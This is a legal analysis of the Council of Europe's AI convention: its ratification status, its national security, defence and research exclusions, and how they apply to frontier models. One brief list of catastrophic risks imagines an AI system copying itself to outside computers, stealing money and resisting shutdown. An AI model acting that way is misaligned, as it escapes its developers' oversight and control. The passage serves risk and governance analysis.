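# The national security exclusion in the Council of Europe's AI convention and the governance of catastrophic risks from frontier models

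## What is the Council of Europe's AI convention, and is it in force?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that would oblige governments to keep the development and use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and is not yet in force. Its parties may exempt AI activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. Both exclusions matter for the most dangerous uses of AI, because armed forces and intelligence agencies are among the customers for the most capable models and have reasons to build their own.

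The Council of Europe is an international organisation separate from the EU, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg. Its 46 member states are the 27 members of the EU and 19 others, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. The IAPP's *Council of Europe's Framework Convention and its implications for global AI governance*, an explainer for privacy professionals, warns against confusing it with the European Council or the Council of the European Union, which are both parts of the EU. Unlike the EU, which can pass laws that apply directly in its member states, the Council of Europe writes treaties, which bind only those who ratify them. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) of 1950, which the European Court of Human Rights enforces.

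A framework convention sets out general duties, which bind the parties from the start, and leaves the detail to national law and later agreements. For example, governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and added binding emission targets five years later in the Kyoto Protocol. The preamble to the AI convention (Council of Europe, 2024) leaves room for "further instruments to address specific issues", so a later protocol on the most capable models is possible in principle. Changing the existing articles would be harder, because under Article 28 an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

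### Who negotiated it, and for what purpose

Work on the convention began in 2019, when the Council's Committee of Ministers set up an ad hoc committee to study whether such a treaty was feasible. A successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, took over in 2022 and wrote the text. All 46 member states took part, along with the EU and eleven non-member states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers, but the drafting group admitted only states.

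*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews, reports that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations. The Commission was still working on the EU's AI Act, and its officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022. Serious bargaining started only in the spring of 2023, and the negotiators finished the text in March 2024.

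The negotiators disagreed most over private companies and national security. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the UK, would accept binding rules only for public bodies and for companies acting on their behalf. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default. Under the compromise, each party must address the risks that private actors create, but it may either apply the treaty's principles to those actors or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU has declared that it will apply the principles through its AI Act.

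US officials wanted the treaty to cover national security uses of AI, Hoxtell reports. They reasoned that any government might one day seek to join, and that a state such as China should not be able to do so while exempting its security services. The Commission could not agree, because EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act and gave it no mandate to include the subject in the treaty. The United States gave way. If the interviewees remember the talks correctly, the exclusion owes less to American pressure than the size of the US security establishment might suggest.

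The treaty's stated aim, in Article 1, is to make activities within the lifecycle of AI systems "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". The lifecycle runs from planning and design through testing and deployment to retirement. Parties must adopt or maintain measures to achieve this aim, and should adjust them to the severity and probability of harm.

According to the Explanatory Report, a commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, the drafters wanted to make sure that each party's existing obligations also apply when AI is involved. They did not intend to regulate AI technologies as such or to create new human rights. The report opens with a notice that it is not "an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation" of the treaty, although it may help readers understand the provisions. Hoxtell notes that the Strasbourg court could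 still consult it. If the report conflicts with an article of the treaty, the article prevails.

### Signatures, ratifications and the missing countries

A signatory becomes a party to a treaty by ratifying it, and is bound once the treaty enters into force. Until then, the general law of treaties requires little more of a signatory than not defeating the treaty's purpose. Under Article 30, five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the AI convention. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed.

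On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The most recent signature was Albania's, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 June. The ratification was the EU's, completed in Chișinău on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026) after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). It counts towards the five ratifications required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member state. Four more ratifications are therefore needed, at least three of them from member states. No further ratification has come to light since October. Even if four governments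 had ratified on 24 October, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

Some websites wrongly report the treaty's entry into force. For example, an August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, a news item on the site of the AI auditing firm BABL AI, gives the date as 1 November 2025, after ratifications by the UK, France, Norway and Moldova among others. The register lists none of these four as having ratified, and France has not signed in its own name. In February 2026, Sir Desmond Swayne, a member of the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, remarked at a hearing for the committee's inquiry *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) that no signatory had yet ratified.

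At the same hearing, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, saw "no significant obstacles" to ratification but called the necessary work extensive. When a member of the House of Lords asked for a date on 23 June 2026, the minister answering gave none (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Switzerland decided in February 2025 to ratify, but the public consultation on its implementing law is scheduled for spring 2027 (Swiss OFCOM, *Artificial intelligence*), so it is not close to ratifying either.

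For the most capable AI, who ratifies matters more than how many do. The table gives the position of the main jurisdictions with AI developers, based on the Dutch Treaty Database and the list of negotiating states.

| Jurisdiction | Took part in the talks | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | 5 September 2024 | No |
| China | No | No | No |
| European Union | Yes | 5 September 2024 | 15 May 2026 |
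| United Kingdom | Yes | 5 September 2024 | No |
| Israel | Yes | 5 September 2024 | No |
| Canada | Yes | 11 February 2025 | No |
| Japan | Yes | 11 February 2025 | No |
| South Korea | No | No | No |
| India | No | No | No |

The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the treaty under the Biden administration. The Trump administration has since rescinded the executive order on AI with which American negotiators had tried to align the text, which makes ratification look less likely. China, home to DeepSeek and Alibaba, cannot sign because Article 30 reserves signature for Council of Europe members, the EU and the outside states that helped to write the text. Other states can join only after the treaty is in force and they have been invited to accede. Under Article 31, an invitation requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

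The entry-into-force rule does not depend on how important the ratifying countries are in AI. Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino have signed, and if those four ratified, the convention would enter into force without binding the United States, China or the UK.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 is ordinary now. The familiar families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The term applies regardless of who uses the model or for what.

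A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or of comparably large and lasting harm. People who worry about such risks from AI mostly have one of the following in mind.

- **Biological weapons.** A small group with modest laboratory training uses a model to work out how to make a contagious virus deadlier, fix its failed experiments and release the result in several airports.
- **Large cyberattacks.** A state or a criminal gang sets a model to find unknown flaws in the software that runs power grids, and shuts down electricity across several countries in midwinter. Hospitals, heating and water pumps fail for weeks.
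- **Loss of control.** An AI system that a developer uses for its own research copies itself to outside computers, earns or steals money to pay for them, and works against attempts to shut it down. Nobody intended this, and nobody can reverse it.

Security agencies could be involved in any of these cases by building the model, using it or trying to prevent the disaster.

The convention does not use the terms "frontier model" or "catastrophic risk". Its definition of an AI system, which the drafters took from the OECD, is broad enough to cover a frontier model. It includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The drafters also knew about the debate over extreme risks, since the Explanatory Report lists the Bletchley Declaration, which governments adopted at the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, among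 the texts that inspired the negotiations. But the dangers the report gives as examples are discrimination, gender inequality, damage to democratic processes, injury to dignity and autonomy, and the use of AI for repression. These are different in kind from a pandemic or a runaway AI system, though the list does not rule those out.

### Four ways a treaty can deal with national security

A treaty that protects rights has to settle what happens when a government invokes national security. It can use an exclusion, a limitation clause, a derogation or an absolute right, which differ greatly. Suppose a security service wants to secretly read a journalist's messages because it suspects one of her sources of planning an attack.

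An **exclusion**, or carve-out, places the activity outside the treaty. The service has to establish only that the operation concerns national security. If the clause is self-judging, the state itself decides whether it applies, so the government's assertion is enough. Nobody can then ask, under that treaty, whether a judge approved the interception or whether it went on too long. The journalist may still have rights under national law or another treaty, because an exclusion applies only to the treaty that contains it. The AI convention has an exclusion for national security, but with an understanding that states will respect international law.

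Under a **limitation clause**, the treaty still covers the surveillance. The journalist has a right to privacy, and the government must justify the service's interference with it by showing that a law allows it and that it is necessary and proportionate to the threat. A court weighs national security as a reason for the interference, but it can still rule against the government. For example, it could accept two weeks of interception under a judge's warrant but condemn a year-long sweep of the whole newsroom.

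A **derogation** is a declared, temporary suspension of some of a treaty's duties during war or public emergency. For example, after a wave of attacks, a government might notify the other parties that it is suspending part of its privacy obligations. Its security service could then read messages without the usual warrant, but only as far as the emergency requires. The suspension is public, and the ordinary rules return when the emergency ends.

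An **absolute right** is one that a government may not restrict or suspend for any reason. The main human rights treaties give this status to freedom from torture but not to privacy. If privacy were absolute, the service would not be allowed to read the messages even if that were the only way to stop the attack. Because freedom from torture is absolute, a service that reads the messages and arrests the source may not torture him for the names of his accomplices, whatever emergency the government has declared and however many lives it believes are at stake.

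## What do the national security and defence exclusions say?

Article 3 of the AI convention, which sets its scope, has separate paragraphs on national security and national defence. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to AI activities related to protecting its national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely, with no similar understanding. Neither paragraph requires a government to show that it needs the exclusion or to tell anyone that it is using it.

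### The words of Article 3(2)

The Council of Europe (2024) issued the convention in English and French. Both texts have equal authority, so either can help resolve ambiguities in the other.

A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities related to protecting its national security, but it may choose to. A government could hold its intelligence services to the treaty's rules for all or some of their work, and Article 22 confirms that parties may protect people more than the treaty demands. The exclusion covers every stage of an AI system's life, including training, testing and use.

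The exclusion in Article 3(2) is not self-judging on its face. Article 16(4), on moratoriums and bans, does use self-judging wording, since it requires a party to assess the need for a ban where "it considers" a use of AI incompatible with human rights. Article 3(2) has no such phrase, so if a government wrongly claims that an activity relates to national security, another party can object that the treaty still applies. The difference is mostly theoretical, because no court has the power to decide which party is right.

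The exclusion covers activities "related to the protection of" national security interests, so the link between an activity and security can be loose. Protecting those interests need not be the activity's main purpose, and the AI need not be necessary for it. For example, a security service might buy a system that searches the private messages of people applying for jobs in its canteen. This would be related to national security because vetting staff helps keep spies out, even if calling applicants' former employers would work as well.

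The English text does not make clear whether the activity or the AI system must have this link. The French text shows that it is the activity, because *liées* ("related") is feminine and agrees with *activités*, not *systèmes*. A spy agency's use of a model therefore does not permanently remove that model from the treaty's scope, which matters for dual-use systems.

Neither the article nor the commentary on it defines "national security". The word "its" limits the exclusion a little, because the interests must be the party's own. If a Norwegian company adapted a model for another country's intelligence service, Norway could rely on the exclusion only if the work also served Norwegian security. Norway could easily argue that it did if the other country were an ally.

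The clause ends with a proviso. A party may exclude these activities "with the understanding that" they "are conducted in a manner consistent with applicable international law", including human rights law, and with respect for the party's democratic institutions and processes. The main legal dispute about the clause is whether this proviso imposes any obligation.

According to paragraph 32 of the Explanatory Report, the Council of Europe's commentary on the convention, the exclusion applies regardless of who carries out the activity. It can therefore cover a company working for an intelligence agency as well as the agency itself. It applies only "if and insofar" as the activity relates to national security. The convention still covers regular police work, even against threats to public security, unless national security is at stake. A police force that uses AI to find burglars would have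 to follow the convention, but perhaps not when it uses the same software on a suspected foreign agent. The words "if and insofar" do not appear in the article itself. They are a reasonable reading of a clause about activities, but a government that wanted a broader reading could point out that the commentary is not authoritative.

### Article 3(4) and national defence

The defence exclusion is a single sentence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It is wider than the security clause because it covers "matters", which need not be activities in the lifecycle of an AI system, and has no proviso. It also gives the parties no choice about whether the treaty applies, although a government can still apply the treaty's principles to its armed forces under national law.

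According to paragraph 36 of the Explanatory Report, the drafters took the wording of the defence exclusion from Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's 1949 Statute, its founding treaty. That provision keeps national defence out of the organisation's work. The paragraph adds that the exclusion does not imply that military AI falls outside international law.

Babická and Giacomin of the International Commission of Jurists, a non-governmental organisation of judges and lawyers, argue in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* that the wording borrowed from the Statute excludes less than it seems to. In their view, the Statute stops the Council of Europe from dealing with military spending, weapons, alliances and the conduct of operations, but it has never put armed forces beyond the organisation's human rights law. The ECHR allows states to derogate from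 some rights in wartime, which would be pointless if it did not apply then. They also warn that technology often starts in the military and is later put to civilian uses that nobody planned.

The treaty does not define the boundary between defence and national security, and many agencies do both kinds of work. The US National Security Agency, for example, intercepts foreign communications and is part of the defence department. A government that wanted to avoid the proviso in Article 3(2) could describe such an agency's AI as a defence matter. How much it would gain depends on whether the proviso has any force.

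### How the wording changed

The early drafts had no exclusion for national security. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which the drafting committee's chair proposed in June of that year, excluded only AI used for national defence. It would have given people rights to an explanation of decisions made with AI and to review by a human, but allowed the law to restrict those rights for national security "where necessary and proportionate in a democratic society". The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from January, kept this structure but used the more general phrase "a legitimate public interest".

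Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that by June 2023 governments were discussing a broader exclusion for national security. In July the chair proposed a different approach in the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The draft's scope article excluded neither national security nor defence. Its chapter on principles would instead have allowed exceptions on grounds including national security and defence, but only where a party's domestic law and international obligations already permitted them. The committee had not yet discussed this proposal when the draft came out.

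It was dropped during the autumn. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December had four options on national security and a separate proposal to exclude AI "used for purposes pertaining to national defence". The table compares the options with the final text.

| Version | What a party may do | Link to national security | Role of international law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | Not apply the convention | AI built or used "to protect essential national security interests" | Condition ("if") |
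| Option A2 | Not apply the convention | Activities that "seek to protect" an essential interest | Condition ("if") |
| Option B | Take protective measures despite the convention | Measures that the party "determines are necessary" | Measures must be "consistent with" the party's obligations |
| Option C | Restrict provisions of the convention | Activities "necessary to protect" essential interests | Condition ("if") |
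| Final Article 3(2) | Not apply the convention | Activities "related to the protection of" its interests | "With the understanding that" |

The final text has the structure of Option A, but its wording is looser at almost every point. With the word "essential", a government would have had to claim that the interest at stake ranked above ordinary security concerns. Stopping a plot to blow up a power station would clearly qualify, while watching a noisy but peaceful protest camp outside an arms factory might not. Without the word, either activity only has to relate to security. Removing it probably made only a modest difference, because each government would have made the first judgement about which of its interests were essential. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which wanted a much narrower clause, also left the word out of its proposal and relied on necessity instead.

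Changing "if" to "with the understanding that" did more damage. Under Options A, A2 and C, a party could use the exclusion only if it conducted the activity lawfully. If an agency broke human rights law, its government would have lost the exclusion and been answerable under the AI convention. The new wording leaves room to argue that the exclusion holds even when the activity is unlawful.

Unlike the other options, Option C would have let a party restrict particular provisions where necessary, so the rest of the treaty could have stayed in place. A security service might have kept an AI system secret from the people it was watching but still had to assess the system's risks and keep records for an oversight body. Under the final text, the treaty does not require the service to disclose the system, assess its risks or keep those records.

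The final text is less permissive on one point than Option B, which would have let each party decide for itself what its security required.

### Is the proviso a condition or a reminder?

Suppose a security service uses AI to analyse an entire city's phone records without legal authority. If the proviso is a condition, the service cannot rely on the exclusion, and the government must apply the AI convention by documenting the system, managing its risks and giving people a way to complain. If the proviso is only a reminder, the service may be violating the ECHR, but the AI convention still does not apply.

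The clause's wording and drafting history favour reading it as a reminder. Three of the four options in the December draft used "if", which the negotiators replaced. They also wrote that the activities "are conducted" lawfully, whereas the treaty normally uses "shall" for duties. The Explanatory Report traces the duty to act lawfully to the human rights treaties that already cover national security, which fits the drafters' aim of creating no new human rights obligations. In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly, Ævarsdóttir (2024) concluded that the reference to human rights obligations "does not change the nature of the exemption".

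The understanding that security activities comply with international law can also reasonably be read as a condition of the exclusion. People who agree to something "on the understanding that" something else will happen are usually setting a condition. Lawyers also try to give every phrase in a treaty some effect, and this one would add very little as a reminder, because Article 21 already provides that nothing in the convention limits existing human rights. The Explanatory Report supports this reading too, since it states that security activities "must" comply with international law, and that where they interfere with human rights they "must" have a basis in law and, where the relevant treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. Babická and Giacomin come close to this reading when they urge governments to use the exception only where they can still guarantee compliance with human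 rights. But they offer this as advice, and they describe the clause itself as a blanket exemption, meaning one that covers a whole field whatever the facts of the case.

The clause seems better read as a reminder than as a condition. Under the general law of treaties, drafting history can help interpret ambiguous text, and here it shows that negotiators dropped plainly conditional wording. The reference to democratic institutions is most likely to add something, since not every human rights treaty protects them as such, but even there the Explanatory Report refers back to each party's own legislation.

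Even if the proviso were a condition, hardly anyone could enforce it. Article 29 covers only disputes between parties, which must settle them by negotiation or another peaceful means they choose. No party can take another to court against its will, and the article gives individuals no role. A person whose phone records the service had analysed could eventually complain to the Strasbourg court, but that court would apply the ECHR rather than the AI convention. National courts may not help either. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data and took part in the talks as a member of the EU delegation, understood that the convention would not apply directly in the parties' legal systems (EDPS, 2024).

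That leaves the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the states that have joined. It may issue recommendations on what the treaty means, and could use one to declare that the proviso is a condition. The recommendation would not be binding, although under the commentary, as Ævarsdóttir notes, parties are expected to take it into account in good faith. The EU plans to stay out of any such discussion. According to the copy of the text on EU Monitor, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, reasons that national security is each member state's sole responsibility under the EU treaties, so the European Commission should not discuss or take any position on AI for national security at the Conference. Member states that ratify for themselves could still raise the subject.

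### What a government need not do

A government that relies on Article 3(2), the national security exclusion, does not have to notify anyone, whereas the Secretary General passes each party's declaration on private companies to all the other parties. The government also does not have to list the programmes it excludes or keep an internal record of its decision to exclude a system, and the exclusion has no time limit.

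A party also does not have to report on the excluded activities. Article 24 requires each party to report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, but only on what it has done about public authorities and private actors under Article 3(1). Ævarsdóttir singled out this omission. A party must therefore describe even a light approach to companies, but it can leave its intelligence services out of the report if it has excluded them.

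The convention's requirement for national oversight does not cover excluded activities either. Article 26 requires each party to have an independent body with the powers and expertise to check "compliance with the obligations in this Convention", but there are no such obligations where the convention does not apply. A parliamentary committee or a data protection authority may have powers over the security services under national law, but the convention does not require a government to create or keep those powers.

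The exclusion is less visible than a derogation, which a government has to announce, or a reservation, by which a state publicly opts out of part of a treaty when it joins. The AI convention bars reservations, except for one that allows federal states to respect the powers of their regions. Other parties can look up whether a federal state has made that reservation, but they have no comparable way to find out how much AI a party has excluded from the treaty on security grounds.

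### Who wanted the exclusion, and who opposed it

Governments left little public record of their reasons, and the December draft does not name the states behind each option. *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page of early documents from the civil liberties group Statewatch, cites a Euractiv report that the United States had asked for closed drafting sessions so that countries' positions would not become public. Ævarsdóttir, who attended plenary meetings for the Assembly, complained that the drafting group settled some compromises on scope at the very end, and that these reached the plenary too late for "meaningful analysis and debate".

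The European Commission's position is the best documented. Hoxtell attributes it to the missing mandate. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reports that the Commission supported leaving out AI systems developed exclusively for national security and defence, in line with EU law. Babická and Giacomin describe the Commission as lobbying for this. Article 3(2) does not include the word "exclusively".

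Thomas Schneider, the chair of the drafting committee, would not commit himself in February 2024, a month before the text was final. He told the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) that exemptions of this kind are "sensitive but sometimes necessary", even in democratic societies.

The organised opposition came mostly from human rights bodies and campaign groups. The Conference of INGOs (CINGO), which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, was an observer on the drafting committee, with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law as its expert representative, according to EDRi's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards*. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* gave negotiators two options. They could leave national security out of the text, so that national courts would weigh it under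 existing human rights treaties, or they could mention it only as a ground for restrictions that are lawful, necessary and proportionate. The ECHR already treats national security the second way, and CINGO saw no reason for an AI treaty to give states more latitude.

CINGO later also argued to the Parliamentary Assembly that if the convention only adapts existing rights to AI, applying it to the security services would not bind them to respect any new rights, so excluding them alone is hard to justify.

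In March 2024 an open letter from civil society organisations and academics, which Ævarsdóttir quotes, argued that "nothing justifies the unconditional waiving of the safeguards" that normally apply to security and defence. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* announced that the free-expression group had joined a coalition with the same demand on national security. Amnesty International also opposed blanket exemptions. The network of Europe's national human rights institutions warned of a gap in protection, particularly for surveillance and data collection. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights did not rule out exemptions, but she wanted any exemption to be based in law, necessary and proportionate.

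In a statement of 11 March 2024, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also criticised the draft for its vague and largely declarative provisions, the possibility that it would cover only public authorities, and its lack of "red lines" banning the most dangerous uses of AI. The statement does not mention national security, so it is not evidence that the EDPS opposed this exclusion.

The most formal challenge came from the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members sit in their national parliaments. Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member, wrote that she could have accepted an opt-out for companies but not "a full exemption of national security". She pointed out that the Council of Europe, unlike the EU, has no limit on its powers over national security, and that both the ECHR and the organisation's updated data protection treaty cover it. The Assembly adopted her proposal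 on 18 April 2024, by 66 votes to 0 according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. Its opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), recommends deleting Article 3(4) and replacing Article 3(2) with a version of Option C. A party could then restrict the convention only where an activity was "necessary to protect its national security or national defence interests" and lawful under international law. The opinion did not bind the governments, whose Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty a month later without either change.

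### The case for the exclusion

Defenders of the exclusion can argue that it removes only the convention's own obligations. A security service that uses AI must still respect the human rights treaties that bind its government, as Articles 3(2) and 21 both confirm. On this view, a second treaty repeating the same rights would create more paperwork for secret programmes but add little protection.

This argument is stronger for some countries than for others. All 46 members of the Council of Europe have accepted the ECHR and its court. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel have not, as CINGO pointed out to the negotiators, and neither has any other state outside Europe that might join later. They have accepted UN human rights treaties, but those treaties have no court to which an individual can apply.

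The argument also leaves out the duties that the AI convention would add. The convention requires governments to assess risks throughout the life of an AI system, to document the system and to put an independent body in charge of oversight. Older treaties, which were not written for AI, require some of this in some circumstances. Article 3(2) lets a security service avoid these routine duties, and CINGO's point that the convention creates no new rights does not account for them either. The duties would be a real burden on an intelligence agency, but that is a stronger reason to adapt them to secret work than to drop them all.

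The other argument for the exclusion is that governments would not have joined without it. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* describes a pattern in human rights law in which fewer states commit to a treaty the more rigid it is. A weaker convention could do more good than a strict one if many more states joined it.

Hoxtell's account supports part of this, since it suggests that a treaty covering national security might well have gone ahead without the EU, the only signatory to have ratified so far. But it also weakens the idea that Washington needed the exclusion, because US officials had argued against it. Even with the exclusion, the treaty still has few parties. Nobody can know how a version with a limitation clause would have fared, although all 46 member states are already party to the ECHR, which has one.

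## Which frontier-model activities would fall outside the convention?

Article 3(3) of the AI convention excludes research and development. Even if a country where companies build frontier models had ratified it and it were in force, most work on a model before its release would therefore fall outside the convention, whether or not a security service was involved. After release the convention would apply, but the government would have wide latitude in how it dealt with companies. The government could also exempt anything its intelligence agencies did with the model, and the convention would not cover military uses.

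### The test

The treaty does not rank its exclusions, and one activity may fall under several of them. The order below starts with the defence exclusion, which has no exceptions.

1. Is the activity a matter of national defence? If it is, the convention does not apply.
2. Is it related to protecting the party's national security interests? If it is, the party may leave it out.
3. Is it research or development on an AI system that is not yet available for use? If it is, the convention does not apply, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
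4. Who carries it out? If it is a public authority or a company acting for one, the party must apply the convention. If it is an independent company, the party must address the risks but may choose how.

Article 3(1) also limits the treaty to activities with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Neither the English nor the French text makes clear whether the activity or the AI system must have this potential. A training run may harm nobody, yet it can produce a model that helps people break into hospital networks. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report refers more than once to systems with the potential to interfere, which suggests that training such a model would meet this requirement.

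The fourth question is easy to answer for ministries, police forces and city councils, since a public authority is any public body at any level of government. Companies working for them are harder to classify. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) compares the treaty's wording with the general rules on when a state is responsible for private conduct. Under those rules, a company's actions count as the state's if the law gives the company governmental powers, or if it acts on the state's instructions or under its control. A firm that decides benefit claims for a ministry would meet this test. A firm that sells the ministry the same chatbot subscription it sells to everyone else probably would not, although the ministry would still have to follow the convention when it used the chatbot.

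### The research exclusion

Under Article 3(3), the convention "shall not apply" to research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use". Unlike the national security clause, this one does not let each party decide whether to apply the convention, although a government can still regulate research under its own law.

The treaty does not define "made available for use" or specify who must be able to use the system. The Explanatory Report lists the stages of an AI system's life and places making a system available after testing and before deployment and operation. This order fits a product released to customers, but it fits less well when the laboratory's own staff are the users.

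The exclusion does not cover "testing or similar activities" carried out in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An ordinary example would be a hospital trying out an unfinished diagnostic system on its patients.

The exception to the research exclusion repeats almost word for word the threshold in Article 3(1), the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If research without that potential is already outside the treaty, and the exception brings research with it back in, the exclusion removes nothing. The exclusion has an effect only if the danger must come from how the developer runs the tests, not from what the model can do. On that reading, the convention does not apply when researchers ask an unreleased model in a sealed laboratory how to make a virus more contagious, however good the answer is, but it does apply if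 they let the model order materials from real suppliers.

It is also unclear how much of a project the convention would cover if one of its tests were dangerous. The Explanatory Report treats harmless testing as a condition of the whole exemption, so one risky test might bring the entire project under the convention. A government could equally read the article as bringing in only that test.

The research exclusion only delays scrutiny of most commercial models. Under paragraph 34 of the Explanatory Report, once research leads to a system that people can use, that system "would need in principle to comply" with the convention, including in its design and development. A company that trained a model on stolen medical records could not defend itself by pointing out that it did so before release.

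The postponement still matters. Paragraph 34 has no counterpart in the article itself, and the words "in principle" leave room for exceptions. Review after release comes too late for harm during development, and it never happens if the developer doesn't release the model. Elsewhere, the Explanatory Report acknowledges that certain AI risks "can only be effectively addressed at the design stage", when Article 3(3) keeps most of the treaty from applying.

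Two provisions still apply during research. Article 13 encourages governments to let developers experiment in controlled environments under official supervision, but leaves the arrangements to each party. Article 25(2) concerns the exchange of information between parties, including about risks that arise in research. It would give a government that learned of a dangerous laboratory result reason to tell the other parties, but it does not require the laboratory to tell the government.

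### Models with both civilian and security uses

Nearly every frontier model is dual-use, because a model that can help a programmer fix a software flaw can also help a spy exploit it. Under paragraph 32 of the Explanatory Report, activities involving dual-use systems stay within the convention "insofar as" the systems are meant for purposes unrelated to national security. So if a tax office and a spy agency used identical copies of a model, only the agency's use would qualify for the exclusion.

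The dual-use rule works less well when a single activity serves both civilian and security purposes. Suppose a company trains one model and plans to sell it to banks and to intelligence agencies. The better reading is that the security exclusion does not apply to the training run, because the company cannot train the banks' part of the model separately. But a government could argue that the run is "related to" national security and that the dual-use rule appears only in the commentary. The commentary also does not specify whose purpose counts when the developer's differs from the customer's.

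Paragraph 36, on national defence, contains no dual-use rule. It would be reasonable to treat civilian uses of a military model in the same way, because a bank's chatbot built on such a model is not a defence matter. But neither the article nor its commentary explains how to divide work that serves both military and civilian purposes.

### How much may a party leave to companies?

Under Article 3(1)(b), each party chooses between applying Chapters II to VI of the treaty to private companies and taking other measures. This choice affects most frontier-model development because private companies build most of the models. A party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may change the declaration at any time.

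By 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, only three of the 21 signatories had made such a declaration.

- Norway will apply Chapters II to VI without qualification.
- Ukraine does not name the other measures that it will take.
- The EU will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, through its AI Act. Development is not on that list, so it is uncertain whether the declaration covers a company that trains a model in the EU but neither sells nor uses it there.

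The other 18 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, can wait until they ratify.

Under the commentary, a party must do more than acknowledge the risks, but it need not pass a new law and may rely on administrative and voluntary measures. A government could therefore publish safety guidance, collect promises from its AI companies and argue that it had done enough. The drafters expected parties that chose this route to develop their approach over time, but the treaty sets no deadline.

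Stoyanova finds it hard to separate the two options. Under both, the treaty binds the state and reaches companies only through what the state does. In her view, the treaty imposes positive obligations, so states must act to prevent harm by private actors as well as avoid causing harm themselves. The first drafts went further and applied "regardless of whether" the actor was public or private, but the text the negotiators published in July 2023 no longer included that language.

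As she argues, Ukraine's option is not an opt-out, since a party that did nothing would break the treaty. But critics can make more specific demands of Norway, which has accepted a list of duties they can compare with its law. Ukraine has promised only to act appropriately, and reasonable governments could disagree for years about what that means.

### Six cases

When a company trains a model that it intends to sell to the public, the training run falls under the research exclusion until release, as long as the tests are safely contained. After release, the government must address the model's risks, including those that come from its design.

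The government might argue instead that the training run protects national security because the country has to stay ahead of its rivals in AI. The dual-use rule counts against this, since the company means to sell the model for ordinary purposes. But if the argument succeeded, it could remove a country's whole AI industry from the treaty and so end the review after release.

Another difficulty is that companies keep training models after release. The Explanatory Report notes that the lifecycle may start again when a system changes substantially, but does not specify how large a change must be for an available system to count as a research project again.

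If the company licenses the same model to an intelligence agency, the party may exclude the agency's use from the convention, along with any work the company does to adapt the model for the agency. The version on public sale stays within the convention.

The two versions can share a dangerous flaw. Suppose the agency's analysts find a prompt that makes the model explain how to produce a nerve agent. If the government has used the exclusion, the convention does not require the agency to warn the company. The government must still address the risks of the public version, but the officials responsible for doing so may not know about the flaw.

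**A model trained on a defence ministry's order** is outside the convention from planning to retirement, whoever does the work. If a company trains the model and later sells a civilian version, the convention would cover the sale and use of that version, but it is unclear whether anyone could review how the company trained the original. Paragraph 34 extends review back to development that the research exclusion covered, but there is no equivalent statement about defence work.

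A company might decide that its best model is too dangerous or too valuable to sell, but still have its staff use it every day to write software and design the next model. It can argue that the model is not yet available, because nobody outside the company can use it. A critic can answer that the treaty refers to systems available "for use", not for sale, and that several thousand employees are using the model.

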